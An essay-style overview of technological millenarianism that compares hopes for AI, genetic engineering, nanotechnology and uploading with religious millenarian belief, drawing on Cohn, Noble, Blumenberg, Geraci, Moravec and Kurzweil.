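# Technological millenarianism: AI, genetic engineering and nanotechnology as promised salvation

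## What is technological millenarianism?

Technological millenarianism is the expectation that new technology will soon end or perfect the present world and bring about a collective, earthly age of well-being. The name extends "millenarianism", a term from the study of religion for the same expectation, usually with God as the agent of the change. Writers who use the longer name apply it mainly to hopes for artificial intelligence (AI), genetic engineering and nanotechnology. These hopes range from the end of poverty to the end of death.

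Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, made a promise of this sort in July 2026. According to The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* (2026), Musk expects robots to create "amazing abundance" within ten years, making money meaningless. "People don't realise that what I'm saying will come to pass," he told the magazine. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*, gives the year as 2036 and explains the reasoning that people want money only for the goods and services it buys, so it will have no purpose once machines produce more of both than anyone could consume.

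Musk's prediction is on its face an economic forecast, and people have attacked it as one. Lichtenberg quotes a reply that calls the premise "beyond ridiculous", since police, doctors and nurses will not work for nothing. The case for comparing the prediction to religion rests on the structure of its promise, in which everyone benefits within a decade, in every part of life, and most of them do nothing to bring it about. Musk names no god and cites no scripture, and although "come to pass" sounds biblical, the phrase is weak evidence.

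### Cohn's five marks

The word "millenarian" goes back to the Book of Revelation, in which Christ and the risen martyrs reign for a thousand years before the final judgment. Scholars now use it for a type of belief found in many traditions. Examples in *Millenarianism, Millennialism, Chiliasm, and Millenarism* (2021), an entry by the research centre CenSAMM, include the Muslim expectation of the Mahdi and the Buddhist expectation of Maitreya, the next Buddha.

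The standard definition comes from the British historian Norman Cohn (1915–2007), whose book *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957) traced heretical and revolutionary sects in northern and central Europe from the eleventh century to the sixteenth. Cohn treated millenarianism as "a particular type of salvationism", in a phrase of 1962 that appears in CDAMM's *Norman Cohn*, an entry in the online *Critical Dictionary of Apocalyptic and Millenarian Movements*. The historian of religion Catherine Wessinger quotes Cohn's definition in full in *New Religious Movements* (2005). The salvation that millenarians expect has five marks:

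- It is collective. The faithful enjoy it together, as a group.
- It is earthly. It happens in this world and not in a heaven elsewhere.
- It is imminent, which for Cohn means both soon and sudden.
- It is total. Life changes utterly, and the result is perfection and no mere improvement.
- It is miraculous. Supernatural agencies bring it about, or help to.

Musk's prediction easily meets the first two marks. The change would come soon, though not obviously suddenly, since factories would have to build the robots year after year. Whether it would be total is debatable. In *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), a transcript of part of the same interview, Musk promises an age in which "anyone can have anything they can think of", which is close to perfection, but he also allows that a world war could derail it and that the risk from AI and robots is "not zero". Cohn's believers had no such doubts about the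 outcome. The prediction plainly fails the fifth mark because it involves no miracle.

Whether faith in technology counts as millenarian therefore depends on how strictly one reads that fifth mark. Cohn elsewhere put it more narrowly, as salvation by agencies that believers consciously regard as supernatural, and no hope placed in a machine could qualify under that wording. Some recent movements, however, await extraterrestrials who will transform the world in accordance with natural law, and their members see nothing supernatural in this. Wessinger therefore loosens the definition by replacing "supernatural" with "superhuman". Wessinger also drops the requirement that salvation be earthly, since groups such as Heaven's Gate hoped to leave the planet. The resulting definition is an imminent passage to a collective salvation, by superhuman agencies, which removes the unpleasant limits of the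 human condition.

A vastly intelligent machine could count as a superhuman agency in this sense. Including it risks stretching the definition to fit the desired case, but Wessinger made the change to accommodate flying-saucer religions, not engineers. The saucer groups believed in unseen beings who contact chosen people, whereas an AI system is a product with an owner and running costs. Calling both "superhuman" may hide an important difference.

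### Catastrophe and progress

Millenarians disagree about how the new age will arrive. In what Wessinger calls catastrophic millennialism ("millennialism" and "millenarianism" are near-synonyms), the old order is so corrupt that a superhuman power must destroy it before the new one can begin. Progressive millennialists are more hopeful about people. They believe that things are improving and that human effort, in harmony with a divine or superhuman plan, will bring about the new age. In Christian theology, the corresponding groups are premillennialists, who expect Christ to return before the thousand years, and postmillennialists, who expect to build the kingdom first.

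The distinction between progressive and catastrophic millenarianism is not firm. The Holy Order of MANS, which began among Californian hippies in the 1960s, had a progressive outlook at first but grew more catastrophic as outsiders opposed it. Wessinger also describes a variant, avertive apocalypticism, in which a prophet announces a disaster that people can still prevent by changing their ways. In the late 1980s, Elizabeth Clare Prophet, the leader of the Church Universal and Triumphant, taught that spoken prayers could hold off nuclear war.

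The St Andrews Encyclopaedia of Theology (SAET) places millenarianism within two broader categories, eschatology and apocalypticism. Eschatology is any doctrine of the last things. Apocalypticism is the kind of eschatology in which history runs on a fixed course towards an imminent crisis and the triumph of good over evil. Millenarianism is a kind of apocalypticism, though the encyclopaedia acknowledges that scholars use the word so variously that any exact definition is partly stipulated. This classification also fits poorly with progressive millennialism, which does not require a crisis.

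### The secular version

The idea of a millenarianism without God is not new, since Cohn saw medieval patterns in Nazism and Soviet communism. John M. Bozeman, a scholar of religion and technology, applied the idea to machines and medicine in a 1997 chapter, *Technological Millenarianism in the United States*. He found the belief among what he called "quasi-religious groups", whose members trust technological innovation to save both the individual and the species. His cases included the eugenics movement, which tried to perfect humanity through controlled breeding, and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later medicine will revive them.

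Susannah Crockford, drawing on Bozeman, defines the term more fully in CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism* (2017, republished 2021) as the belief that technological innovation will bring either a golden age or the destruction of the human race. Believers share Christian millenarians' criticism of the present world and expect the same perfected conditions, but through technology rather than the Second Coming. They treat technology as the answer to all human problems, social as well as physical, and assume that more of it necessarily makes things better. Crockford distinguishes this from the moderate view that technology improves the quality of life without bringing immortality.

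Crockford's definition is wider than Cohn's because it includes people who predict that AI will kill everybody, with nothing to follow. Cohn's excludes them because it requires that somebody be saved. The narrower definition seems better. A forecast of extinction may resemble the first half of an apocalypse, but millenarians also promise a better world afterwards, which distinguishes them from people who are merely afraid.

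The label itself should also be used carefully because, as CenSAMM notes, liberal political writers have used millenarian language to dismiss rivals on the left and the right as fanatics. Calling a forecast millenarian can be a description or an insult, and writers can easily slip from one into the other.

### The technologies

Artificial intelligence is the attempt to make machines do things that would take intelligence if a person did them. It became a field of research at a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. For most of its history, each AI system did one thing, such as playing checkers. Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a system that matches people across the range of cognitive work. Definitions differ. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's, which Crockford quotes, requires "common sense and an effective ability to learn, reason, and plan" in many domains.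 Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field.

In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good supplied the argument that links the two. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual work would also surpass them at designing machines. It could build a successor better than itself, which could do the same. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. The argument holds only if each improvement is no harder to find than the last, or at least not much harder, and critics have disputed that premise. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in 2017 that bottlenecks and diminishing returns would keep progress roughly linear.

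The singularity is the name for what might follow an intelligence explosion. Physicists use the word for the point inside a black hole where known laws no longer apply. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 that John von Neumann had spoken of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, tied the idea to superhuman intelligence in a 1993 talk and expected the event by 2030 at the latest. People often confuse the singularity, a claim about how little anyone can foresee after an intelligence explosion, with the explosion itself. Bostrom takes the explosion seriously but rejects singularity predictions.

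The other technologies act more directly on the body. Genetic engineering is the deliberate alteration of an organism's DNA. CRISPR, which researchers first used on human embryos in 2015, can in principle make changes that a person's children inherit. Molecular nanotechnology is the proposed manufacture of materials and devices atom by atom, using machines the size of molecules. It is much more ambitious than the fine coatings and particles that industry sells as nanotechnology. Supporters of cryonics count on something like molecular nanotechnology to repair tissue damaged by freezing.

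Mind uploading would go further and do away with the body. A computer would reproduce the pattern of activity in someone's brain, and the person would live on as the running program. This would make someone immortal only if a person is nothing more than such a pattern. Otherwise, the program would be a close copy of someone who has died.

### Salvation from outside

In the clearest religious cases, rescue comes from an outside power that the people being saved do not control. Followers of the Ghost Dance, a nineteenth-century Native American movement, hoped their rites would move divine forces to act against their oppressors, but they could not direct those forces. By contrast, a town that taxes itself to build a hospital relies on its own efforts, however much the hospital changes local life. Progressive millennialists fall in between, since they do much of the work themselves but rely on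 a plan that is not theirs.

Machines are a difficult case because people build them, which looks like the opposite of outside help. Engineers write the programs, investors pay for them, and governments can license or forbid the result.

One way around the difficulty is to separate the builders from everybody else. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) describes a six-step millenarian story, from a soiled world to utopia, in which the technologist replaces the divine rescuer as the one person able to make superintelligence safe. The rest of humanity would then be saved by others. That is true, but it isn't enough to make a movement millenarian, since vaccination isn't millenarian even though most people neither invented nor control the vaccines that protect them.

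Good's argument gives a better answer. If machines come to design their own successors, people will have started a process they cannot steer. Musk, who builds both AI and robots, accepts something like this. In *Elon Musk on AI* he compares humans beside a far more intelligent AI to chimpanzees, which are hard to imagine in charge, and says of the advance of AI and robots that "even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't". Humans would create this power but not control it, which is enough to meet the definition, provided believers expect that loss of control. Superintelligence is the natural candidate, while gene therapy is a poor one because a doctor chooses each change. Uploading and schemes for merging people with machines raise a different problem, because if the saved themselves become the superhuman power, it is no longer separate from them.

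The same forecast can therefore count as millenarian or not depending on who makes it. Lichtenberg reports that the investor Vinod Khosla agreed with Musk that money might not matter in 2036, but "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Khosla keeps the date and the abundance but makes the outcome depend on voters and governments, which leaves much of the rescue to the people it is meant for.

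### A checklist for cases

Cohn's marks don't cover what happens to a belief when the appointed day passes. CenSAMM lists the reinterpretation of disappointed expectations among the recurring features of millenarian movements, and moving the date is a simple way to reinterpret them. Musk repeated his prediction in September 2026, and Fore (2026), in *Elon Musk says money might 'not even matter' in the future*, remarks that he "has kept pushing back the timeline". Delay alone proves little, since bridges and software also run late. One commenter quoted by Lichtenberg thought Musk was usually right in the end, but ten to fifteen years too early. Repeated delays count against a forecast when the predicted date stays just as far away and there is no progress toward the predicted outcome.

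The seven questions below can be asked about any particular hope. The answer to two or three of them may be yes even for an ordinary forecast, so the pattern of answers matters more than any single one.

1. Does the promise extend to a whole community, or to humanity?
2. Will it come true on earth, within history?
3. Is it due soon, and all at once?
4. Does it end the basic limits of human life, or only ease some of them?
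5. Does it need a power beyond ordinary human effort, whether supernatural or merely superhuman?
6. Is that power outside the people it saves, so that they neither are it nor control it?
7. When the date comes near, does it move?

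## Does the hope of salvation through technology descend from Christianity?

Two movements can give the same answers to all seven questions without sharing a history. Illness, toil and death trouble people everywhere, and some may arrive at the idea of a general rescue without drawing on scripture. Scholars who compare technological hopes with religious ones often make the stronger claim that the technological hopes descend from the religious ones. In *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci writes that the salvation promised by science and technology "has its roots in Christian theology". On this view, researchers in AI and robotics adopted the apocalyptic outlook of American Christians and combined it with machines from science fiction.

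Resemblance alone cannot show that the hope of salvation through technology descends from Christianity. The best evidence is documented influence, as when an inventor cites a prophecy or explains a machine by a religious belief. Shared vocabulary is weaker, because English-speaking atheists can also use words like "paradise" and "miracle". Resemblance without either is weaker still. The political theorist Ben Jones explains why in *The Hazards of Studying Secular Apocalyptic Thought*. A text influenced by a religious tradition will contain similar images, but similar images do not prove influence, just as a wet driveway does not prove that it rained if the neighbour owns a sprinkler. Jones would call secular thinkers apocalyptic only if they mention religious apocalyptic texts, figures or ideas. He admits that this rule will miss people who borrowed without saying so. In those cases, he thinks,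 scholars should say that they cannot know.

### From the monasteries to Francis Bacon

The historian of technology David F. Noble argued in detail in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that the hope of salvation through technology descends from Christianity. In his introduction, which The Frailest Thing's *The Religion of Technology* (2011) quotes at length, he denies that he is merely likening engineers to priests and writes that technology and religion "have evolved together". The Frailest Thing's *Revisiting "The Religion of Technology"* (2012) explains his view that many engineers no longer notice the religious aim because a secular vocabulary hides it from them. Noble disliked the connection and hoped to break it.

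In medieval Christian teaching, God made Adam in his own likeness and gave him dominion over the earth, and Adam lost much of both at the Fall, when he sinned. Ancient philosophers had looked down on craft, and Augustine, according to the medievalist Lynn White, feared that the harm from poisons and military machines might outweigh the good that human ingenuity did. But in the ninth century the philosopher John Scotus Erigena argued that the mechanical arts, crafts such as building and metalwork, could help people recover part of what Adam had lost. Noble called this "a turning-point in the ideological history of technology". In his reading, Benedictine monks came to treat work and its tools as a means of grace. In the twelfth century Hugh of St Victor, a canon in Paris, developed the idea that these arts restore the divine likeness.

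The idea that people can repair Adam's loss a little at a time is not yet millenarian, because it involves no crisis and no date. Noble traces the sense of urgency to Joachim of Fiore, a Calabrian abbot who divided history into ages of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit and expected the third to begin soon, on earth. In the thirteenth century the Franciscan friar Roger Bacon joined the two ideas. He believed that inventions would help Christians withstand Antichrist and that the growth of knowledge was a sign that the kingdom was close.

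Christianity's influence on these men is documented. They wrote about tools in terms of the Fall because they believed in it. It is much less clear that their theology produced any tools. Michael Barnes, a professor of religious studies, argues in Metanexus' *Review of David F. Noble's "The Religion of Technology"* that the inventions generally came first. Europeans had the horse collar and better glass before Joachim wrote, and people who liked such things then found religious reasons for them, partly to avoid suspicion of worldliness or magic. Erigena wrote before Joachim, which weakens the point, but he had few immediate followers. According to First Things' *Mechanical arts*, which summarises the historian Steven Walton, philosophers kept the mechanical arts out of their canon until the twelfth century. *Visionaries fulfilling the divine plan*, In Trust's sympathetic retelling of Noble's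 story, even suggests that the horse collar and the iron plough may have changed their minds. A religious justification could still have mattered by helping a workshop get money or protection, but Noble has to show a good deal more than that.

Some of the medievalists Noble drew on are also more cautious than he is. White had argued that Christian belief gave Europe its distinctive attitude to technology. According to The Frailest Thing's *Christianity and the History of Technology* (2012), George Ovitt, whose study of medieval labour Noble used, found good reason to qualify that thesis heavily.

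The evidence that Christian belief shaped hopes for technology is as good for Francis Bacon (1561–1626), the English statesman and philosopher, as it is for the friars. At the end of the *Novum Organum* (1620), Bacon wrote that humanity lost both its innocence and its dominion over nature at the Fall, and that religion could repair the first loss and the arts and sciences the second. The engraved title page carries a line from the Book of Daniel foretelling that knowledge will increase, which many of his contemporaries took as a sign of the last days. Bacon's followers around the reformer Samuel Hartlib went further and counted each advance in mastering nature as a step towards the millennium.

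The historian Keith Thomas, who reviewed Noble's book for The New York Review of Books in 1998, accepts that early modern science had a strongly religious dimension, but he objects that Noble treats two different beliefs as one. Many Christians of the time thought the Last Judgment was near, which gave them no reason to improve life on earth. Only the smaller group that expected the saints to rule on earth for a thousand years before the Judgment had a religious motive to improve it. Thomas also doubts that this motive made much practical difference, since scientists in France and the Netherlands did about as well without it.

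### The modern engineers

Noble traces this hope through the Freemasons, who helped to found engineering schools, and through the French philosopher Auguste Comte, who looked to science for mankind's "ultimate regeneration". In the United States, John Adolphus Etzler's *The Paradise Within the Reach of All Men* (1833) promised a paradise achieved by machinery. Edward Bellamy's novel *Looking Backward* (1888), set in a technological utopia in the year 2000, inspired hundreds of socialist clubs. Books like these are the best support for Noble's argument in the secular age, because an engineer who had never opened the Book of Revelation could still have picked up its hopes from Bellamy.

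For the twentieth century, Noble relies more on what scientists and engineers believed and said, and his examples vary considerably in what they can show.

| Figure | What Noble points to | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Samuel Morse (an earlier case) | Morse invented the telegraph to spread the Christian message. | Documented influence, if Noble has the motive right |
| Wernher von Braun, rocket designer | He held millenarian convictions and became a born-again Christian. | Personal faith, though he had built rockets for years before his conversion |
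| The Apollo astronauts | One crew read Genesis to the world from lunar orbit, and Edwin Aldrin took communion on the moon. | Personal faith, which does not explain why a government paid for the flights |
| Robert Oppenheimer, physicist | He named the first nuclear test "Trinity", with a John Donne poem in mind. | Shared vocabulary |
| A founder of the Human Genome Project | He called the project a "vision of the grail". | Shared vocabulary |
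| AI researchers | Some hoped to download their minds into machines and escape death. | Likeness, since Noble concedes that most were professed agnostics or atheists |

Thomas pokes fun at the argument from names. NASA called its projects Mercury and Apollo and its moon rocket Saturn, so by the same reasoning Noble could have concluded that the ancient gods still rule the modern mind. Barnes makes the more damaging point that Noble doesn't show what proportion of engineers connected their work with their faith, or whether the people who paid for the work did. Noble's own earlier books credited the US Air Force and large corporations with driving technology forward. Christian millenarianism can also hardly account for Japanese inventors or the Soviet space programme.

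The phrase "religion of technology" is also too broad. Thomas finds at least five meanings in it: recovery from the Fall, preparation for the millennium, the private faith of evangelical engineers, the wish to make life easier, and the attempt to use powers people once reserved for God. The wish to make life easier has no special tie to Christianity. If it counts as religious, almost every inventor counts as religious too, and no evidence could show otherwise.

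### Fedorov and Bernal

Christian influence is much clearer in the case of Nikolai Fedorov (1829–1903), a Moscow librarian and Orthodox Christian who proposed that humanity should use science to raise all the dead. He reasoned that the living owe their lives to their ancestors and so have a duty to give life back. Scientists would learn to gather and reassemble the scattered particles of dead bodies, and each generation would restore the one before. Since the earth could not hold everyone who had ever lived, people would have to settle other planets.

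Fedorov thought God wanted human beings to carry out the resurrection themselves, using science. He read the prophecies of doom as warnings of what would happen if they refused. In Wessinger's terms, that makes him both a progressive and an avertive millennialist.

The line from Fedorov to transhumanism, the movement to transcend human biology through technology, is harder to trace. The rocket theorist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky read in Fedorov's library as a teenager, but scholars disagree about how much of Fedorov's philosophy he absorbed. In *The politics of transhumanism and the techno-millennial imagination, 1626–2030* (2012), the sociologist and transhumanist James Hughes includes Fedorov among the movement's forerunners, but says the recovery of this history is only just beginning. English-speaking transhumanists probably didn't get their hopes from Fedorov, since their own historians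 were still rediscovering him.

J. D. Bernal (1901–1971), an Irish-born crystallographer who grew up Catholic and became a Marxist, stands closer to them. His essay *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) takes its title from the traditional Christian list of the soul's enemies. The world is the limit on space and energy, which people would overcome by living in hollow globes, some ten miles across, built in orbit from asteroids and other matter. The flesh is the body, which surgeons would replace with machinery until only the brain remained, wired to other brains. The devil is human irrationality, which Bernal hoped psychologists would defeat. In the distant future, humanity might dissolve into light. People who preferred the old life could stay on earth, perhaps in a well-run human zoo.

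Bernal plainly chose his Christian vocabulary here on purpose. He took a list of problems from the Church, but his solutions came from physics and physiology and owe nothing obvious to Revelation. Hughes credits Bernal with a lasting strand of transhumanism, the idea of people living in space in altered bodies with their brains linked to machines. The movement's name came from the British biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote in 1957 that humanity could transcend itself and that "we need a name for this new belief". Huxley was not a Christian, but he had long wanted a religion without revelation, and "belief" accurately described what he was offering.

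### The quarrel over progress

An older argument about the idea of progress underlies Noble's history. The German philosopher Karl Löwith made it in *Meaning in History* (1949) and gave a short version in *The Theological Implications of the Philosophy of History*, a paper of the same period. Löwith says Greek writers saw history, like nature, as a cycle of growth and decay. Polybius admired the Roman general Scipio for reflecting, as Carthage fell, that Rome would one day fall too. The Hebrew prophets and the Christians instead looked forward to a single fulfilment that would give all earlier events their meaning. Voltaire, who invented the term "philosophy of history", replaced God's providence with human reason but still saw history as moving forward. Löwith therefore concludes that modern people who believe in a better world are "still Jews and Christians".

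Voltaire is good evidence for Löwith's claim that the idea of progress came from Christianity. He wrote with Bishop Bossuet's Christian history constantly in mind, and took up the story at Charlemagne, where Bossuet had stopped. Beyond such cases, Löwith argues largely by elimination that the idea of universal progress must have come from the Bible because the Greeks didn't have it. That overlooks the possibility that someone thought of it later, for new reasons.

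Eric Voegelin, a political philosopher who fled Austria after the Nazi takeover in 1938, made a similar argument about politics. He held that communists and Nazis were satisfying a desire for perfection that religion no longer met. His phrase for this was "immanentising the eschaton", which means trying to bring about in the present world the end of history that Christians place beyond time. He called such movements Gnostic, after ancient sects that thought the world was a botched creation and that secret knowledge offered a way out.

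The sociologist Paul O'Connor applies the idea to Silicon Valley in VoegelinView's *Technological Religions*. Most of his evidence consists of similarities between religious and technological hopes, and his explanation of why people now place these hopes in computers does not depend on their descent from Christianity. He observes that nobody sought spiritual communion with the steam engine. Computers lend themselves to it because they extend memory and reasoning, which people have long associated with the divine.

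Judith Shklar, another political theorist, rejected this way of arguing in 1965. She pointed out that communists never promised eternal salvation, and without that promise they were not millenarians. Her objection applies less well to technology, since Fedorov and the advocates of mind uploading promise an escape from death.

Anyone who claims that the hope of salvation through technology descends from Christianity has to say which Christians it came from, because the Catholic Church has repeatedly rejected the literal reading of Revelation's thousand years. Barrios Pérez (2021) notes in *De la promesa de salvación a la religión tecnológica* that it did so most recently in 1944. In 1983 the philosopher Reinhart Maurer asked how a longing for salvation could have moved people to master this world when the dominant theology placed salvation outside it. Maurer answered that Christians had come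 to see all human history as directed towards one goal, and that their belief in a God who became flesh made it possible to place that goal on earth. Barrios Pérez distrusts this account because it presents history as an advance towards the control of nature, and prefers to ask which values the two traditions share. On either account, the most likely source is people on the edge of the Church, such as Joachim's followers, rather than the Church's own teaching.

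Hans Blumenberg, another German philosopher, attacked Löwith's thesis in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966, in English 1983). "Secularisation" had long meant the state's seizure of church property, and Blumenberg held that anyone who calls an idea secularised should have to prove a seizure, by identifying the property and showing that the Church rightfully owned it and that somebody took it. He accepted that the modern age is "unthinkable without" Christianity, but thought this proved none of these things.

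He then argued that progress fails the test, because Christian eschatology expects an event to break into history from outside, whereas people who believe in progress extend into the future something they already see around them. By the time the idea of progress appeared, Christians mostly regarded the last days with dread, which was unlikely to inspire a doctrine of hope. If disappointment over Christ's delayed return had turned people towards earthly improvement, it should have done so more than a thousand years earlier.

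Blumenberg found other origins for the idea of progress. Astronomers had learned that observations grow more accurate as the record lengthens, so a science could advance over centuries in a way no single scholar could. In the seventeenth century, writers stopped treating ancient art as a permanent standard that nobody could match. These experiences supported a modest belief that people who work by a shared method can keep improving things. Later thinkers stretched this belief into a law of all history. Blumenberg argues that they did so because Christianity had taught Europeans to expect an answer to the question of what history as a whole is for, which the Greeks had never asked. When the Christian answer lost its authority, the question remained, and they had to use progress to answer it. Blumenberg calls this "reoccupation".

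The theory fits Bernal well, and it suggests a way to separate technical forecasts about AI from claims about the purpose of existence. Someone can predict that computers will improve without drawing on theology. But the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, whom Noble cites, said there had been three great steps in the history of the universe: its creation, the appearance of life and the advent of artificial intelligence. His claim answers the old question of purpose, whether or not it had a religious source.

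Blumenberg draws his contrast too sharply for some of the people in this story. Joachim expected the new age inside history, and Hartlib's circle thought they were helping to build it, so for them God's plan and human progress were one process. Jones notes that some scholars of eschatology, among them Ernest Tuveson, would not accept the contrast. I. J. Good's intelligence explosion falls between the two sides as well. It extrapolates from something already under way, the design of machines, yet it would end ordinary history abruptly. A person can therefore reach a conclusion that looks like eschatology by an engineering argument with no theology in it. (Nor would a religious ancestor make the conclusion false.)

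### A longer ancestry

Hughes argues that the hope is ancient, found in many cultures and much older than Christianity. Gilgamesh seeks immortality, Isaiah foresees the end of death, and a Buddhist scripture promises lives of 80,000 years under a righteous king. Enlightenment writers then proposed a new way to fulfil these wishes. The date 1626 in Hughes's title refers to Bacon's *New Atlantis*, in which a scientific elite works to cure disease, prolong life and make new species. Condorcet and William Godwin thought that people might overcome death through reason, and Denis Diderot imagined taking brains apart and later reassembling them. Hughes then traces the hope through Bellamy, the eugenicists and Bernal to the transhumanist groups of the 1980s and after.

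If Hughes is right, Christianity is one of several related traditions, not the source of the others. His ancient evidence, however, shows only similarity. Gilgamesh and the advocates of uploading both want to escape death, a wish neither needed to learn from anyone. His modern evidence begins with Bacon, the author whose Christian reasons are best documented. Diderot supports Hughes's case better, since he was an atheist and reached similar ideas without believing in the Fall.

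Hughes also has a stake in the answer. *James Hughes on Apocalypticism and Millennialism* (Cannon, 2008) mentions that he was a director of the World Transhumanist Association, and a pedigree that runs from Gilgamesh through the Enlightenment is more flattering to the movement than descent from a Christian heresy. Even so, he says that the movement's egalitarian wing, to which he belongs, also has "distinctly millenarian possibilities".

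He also reports a 2007 survey of the association, which had about 5,000 members. More than nine in ten respondents expected progress to come from human accomplishment rather than divine intervention, grace or redemption, and only 8 per cent were Christian. These results fit poorly with Noble's claim that religious belief suffuses the technological enterprise, but they are consistent with Löwith's central argument that people can give up God and keep the structure of the Christian story.

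The Mormon Transhumanist Association is the clearest modern case of a declared link between religion and the hope of salvation through technology. In a 2006 document, its members matched the Mormon Millennium with the singularity point by point, from the nearness of the change to the transfiguration of bodies. But both sets of beliefs already existed, so the document cannot show that one came from the other.

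## How closely do hopes for AI match religious millenarianism?

Hopes for AI vary a good deal in how closely they resemble religious ones. The most detailed comparison is Robert Geraci's *Apocalyptic AI* (2008). Geraci finds the same three main elements in early Jewish and Christian apocalypses as in popular books about robotics and AI: alienation within the world, the desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of human beings so that they can live there in purified bodies.

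*The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2010) bases its account of the ancient movements on the Book of Revelation, Paul's letters and Jewish writings such as 4 Ezra and 1 Enoch. In these texts, God is about to defeat the evil powers that make good people suffer. God will then establish a kingdom free of evil. Sinful human beings could not live there as they are, so they will receive glorified, angelic bodies. God planned all of this in advance.

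Two men wrote most of the modern books. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who worked at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999). Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, wrote *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

### Geraci's three elements

In Geraci's reading, Moravec and Kurzweil feel alienated from their own bodies because people learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades of thinking. Moravec considered the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst thing about dying. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil complains that the brain's basic signals are several million times slower than electronic circuits, and that "our version 1.0 biological bodies" are frail and need tiresome maintenance.

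For Moravec and Kurzweil, the new world is cyberspace. They expect machines to overtake human intelligence, spread through the universe and turn its matter into one enormous computer. Moravec called this the "Mind Fire". Kurzweil describes the universe waking up as "dumb" matter becomes "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence".

Uploading is the counterpart of the purified bodies in religious millenarianism. A mind running as software can copy itself and so need never die. It would live in a robot at first and later in a simulation, where, Kurzweil writes, "a virtual body will do just fine". The dead could also come back, because both men think that a person is a pattern of neural activity and that an exact enough replica would therefore be as good as the original.

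Kurzweil means this literally. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a chapter of *More Everything Forever*, the science writer Adam Becker describes Kurzweil's plan to revive his father. Kurzweil has kept fifty boxes of his father's letters, music and bills. An AI would study them, send tiny robots to collect DNA from the grave, and send more into Kurzweil's brain to retrieve his memories. According to Business Standard's *Robots in your veins* (2024), he has since talked with a chatbot trained on his father's writings, which he calls "the first step in bringing my father back".

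Geraci sees the belief that progress is inevitable as a counterpart to God's plan. Moravec started from Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles every couple of years. Kurzweil made it part of a wider "law of accelerating returns", under which biological and technological evolution speed up because each advance supplies better tools for the next. Geraci and Robinson (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, add that Revelation and Moravec's account both have two stages. In Revelation, Christ reigns on earth before God makes the New Jerusalem. In Moravec's account, robots give people a life of leisure, which he calls "comfortable tribalism", before minds leave biology behind.

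Some of this resemblance is specific enough to matter, because few people expect the dead to return in new bodies to a remade cosmos, whereas nearly everyone dislikes illness and would like a better world. However, Geraci has to reinterpret the first element, dualism, heavily. The ancient writers divided the world into good and evil, but he and Robinson describe the division in the AI books as one between mind and body, or software and hardware. For example, 4 Ezra asks why God lets the wicked prosper, while Moravec wanted a better brain.

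### Moravec's cyberspace

Moravec's future is also much less like heaven than Geraci's summary suggests. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) imagines a market in which uploaded people and AIs trade their work for memory and computing time. Those who earn too little "shrink and disappear". Uploaded humans would be clumsy there and do badly. To compete, they would give up their simulated bodies, then replace their ways of thinking piece by piece with programs bought from the AIs. The resulting mind "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

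The resurrection in this essay is almost an accident, and love and justice play no part in it. Vast minds might occasionally think about the human past, much as people sometimes think about a particular bacterium, and could do so in enough detail that the person they remembered would live again. They might recreate the history accurately or improve it for artistic effect.

In *Mind Children*, Moravec predicted that cultural change would sweep humanity away and that humanity's "artificial progeny" would take its place. He did not regard this as oblivion, because the machines would be humanity's heirs. But Cohn's definition of millenarianism requires a group that enjoys salvation together, and it is hard to say who that group would be in Moravec's future.

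Kurzweil fits Cohn's definition much better. In his questions and answers about *The Singularity Is Near*, he expects tiny robots to overcome pollution and poverty and greatly lengthen life. He also promises that people will live as long as they want, which he calls "subtly different" from living forever. By 2024 he was predicting "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds more than a year to the human lifespan each year. According to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* (2024), he thinks the first person to live to 1,000 may already be alive. His promise is collective, earthly, imminent and close to total. The fit is doubtful only on the checklist's sixth question, whether the saving power lies outside the people it saves, because Kurzweil expects people to merge with the machines.

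### The contrast with Japan

Geraci thinks engineering alone does not produce these hopes, because they are absent in Japan, where people also build robots. In Shinto, the country's indigenous tradition, a sacred power known as *kami* can reside in trees, rocks and manufactured objects, so a robot can have a spirit without being more intelligent than humans. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the buddha-nature, the potential for buddhahood, though he denied that anyone could be sure a robot would ever become conscious.

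Ordinary people acted on such ideas. In the early days of industrial robots, factories often had Shinto priests perform rites when the machines arrived, and workers brought flowers. In 1928 some visitors prayed to a golden automaton that Makoto Nishimura had built to celebrate Emperor Hirohito's accession.

In these examples the machines join a sacred world that already exists, and nobody has to leave the body or wait for history to end. This weakly supports Geraci's view that religion affects which hopes people attach to robots, since Japan and the United States differ in many other ways. Geraci says the research on Japan needs considerably more data. Syed Mustafa Ali, whose critique Geraci and Robinson summarise, objects that the whole analysis leaves out the history and politics of race and colonialism.

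### Kurzweil and the Rapture

*The Singularity and the Rapture*, by the theologian Cole-Turner (2012), compares Kurzweil with modern rather than ancient Christians. It concentrates on Hal Lindsey, an American evangelical who published *The Late Great Planet Earth* with Carole Carlson in 1970. Lindsey expected the Rapture, in which Christ takes all true believers into the air and gives them bodies that never age or hurt. In Lindsey's account, seven years of Tribulation follow, in which the Antichrist brings first peace and then war. Christ then returns, rules for a thousand years, puts down a final revolt, and takes the galaxy apart atom by atom to make a new heaven and earth.

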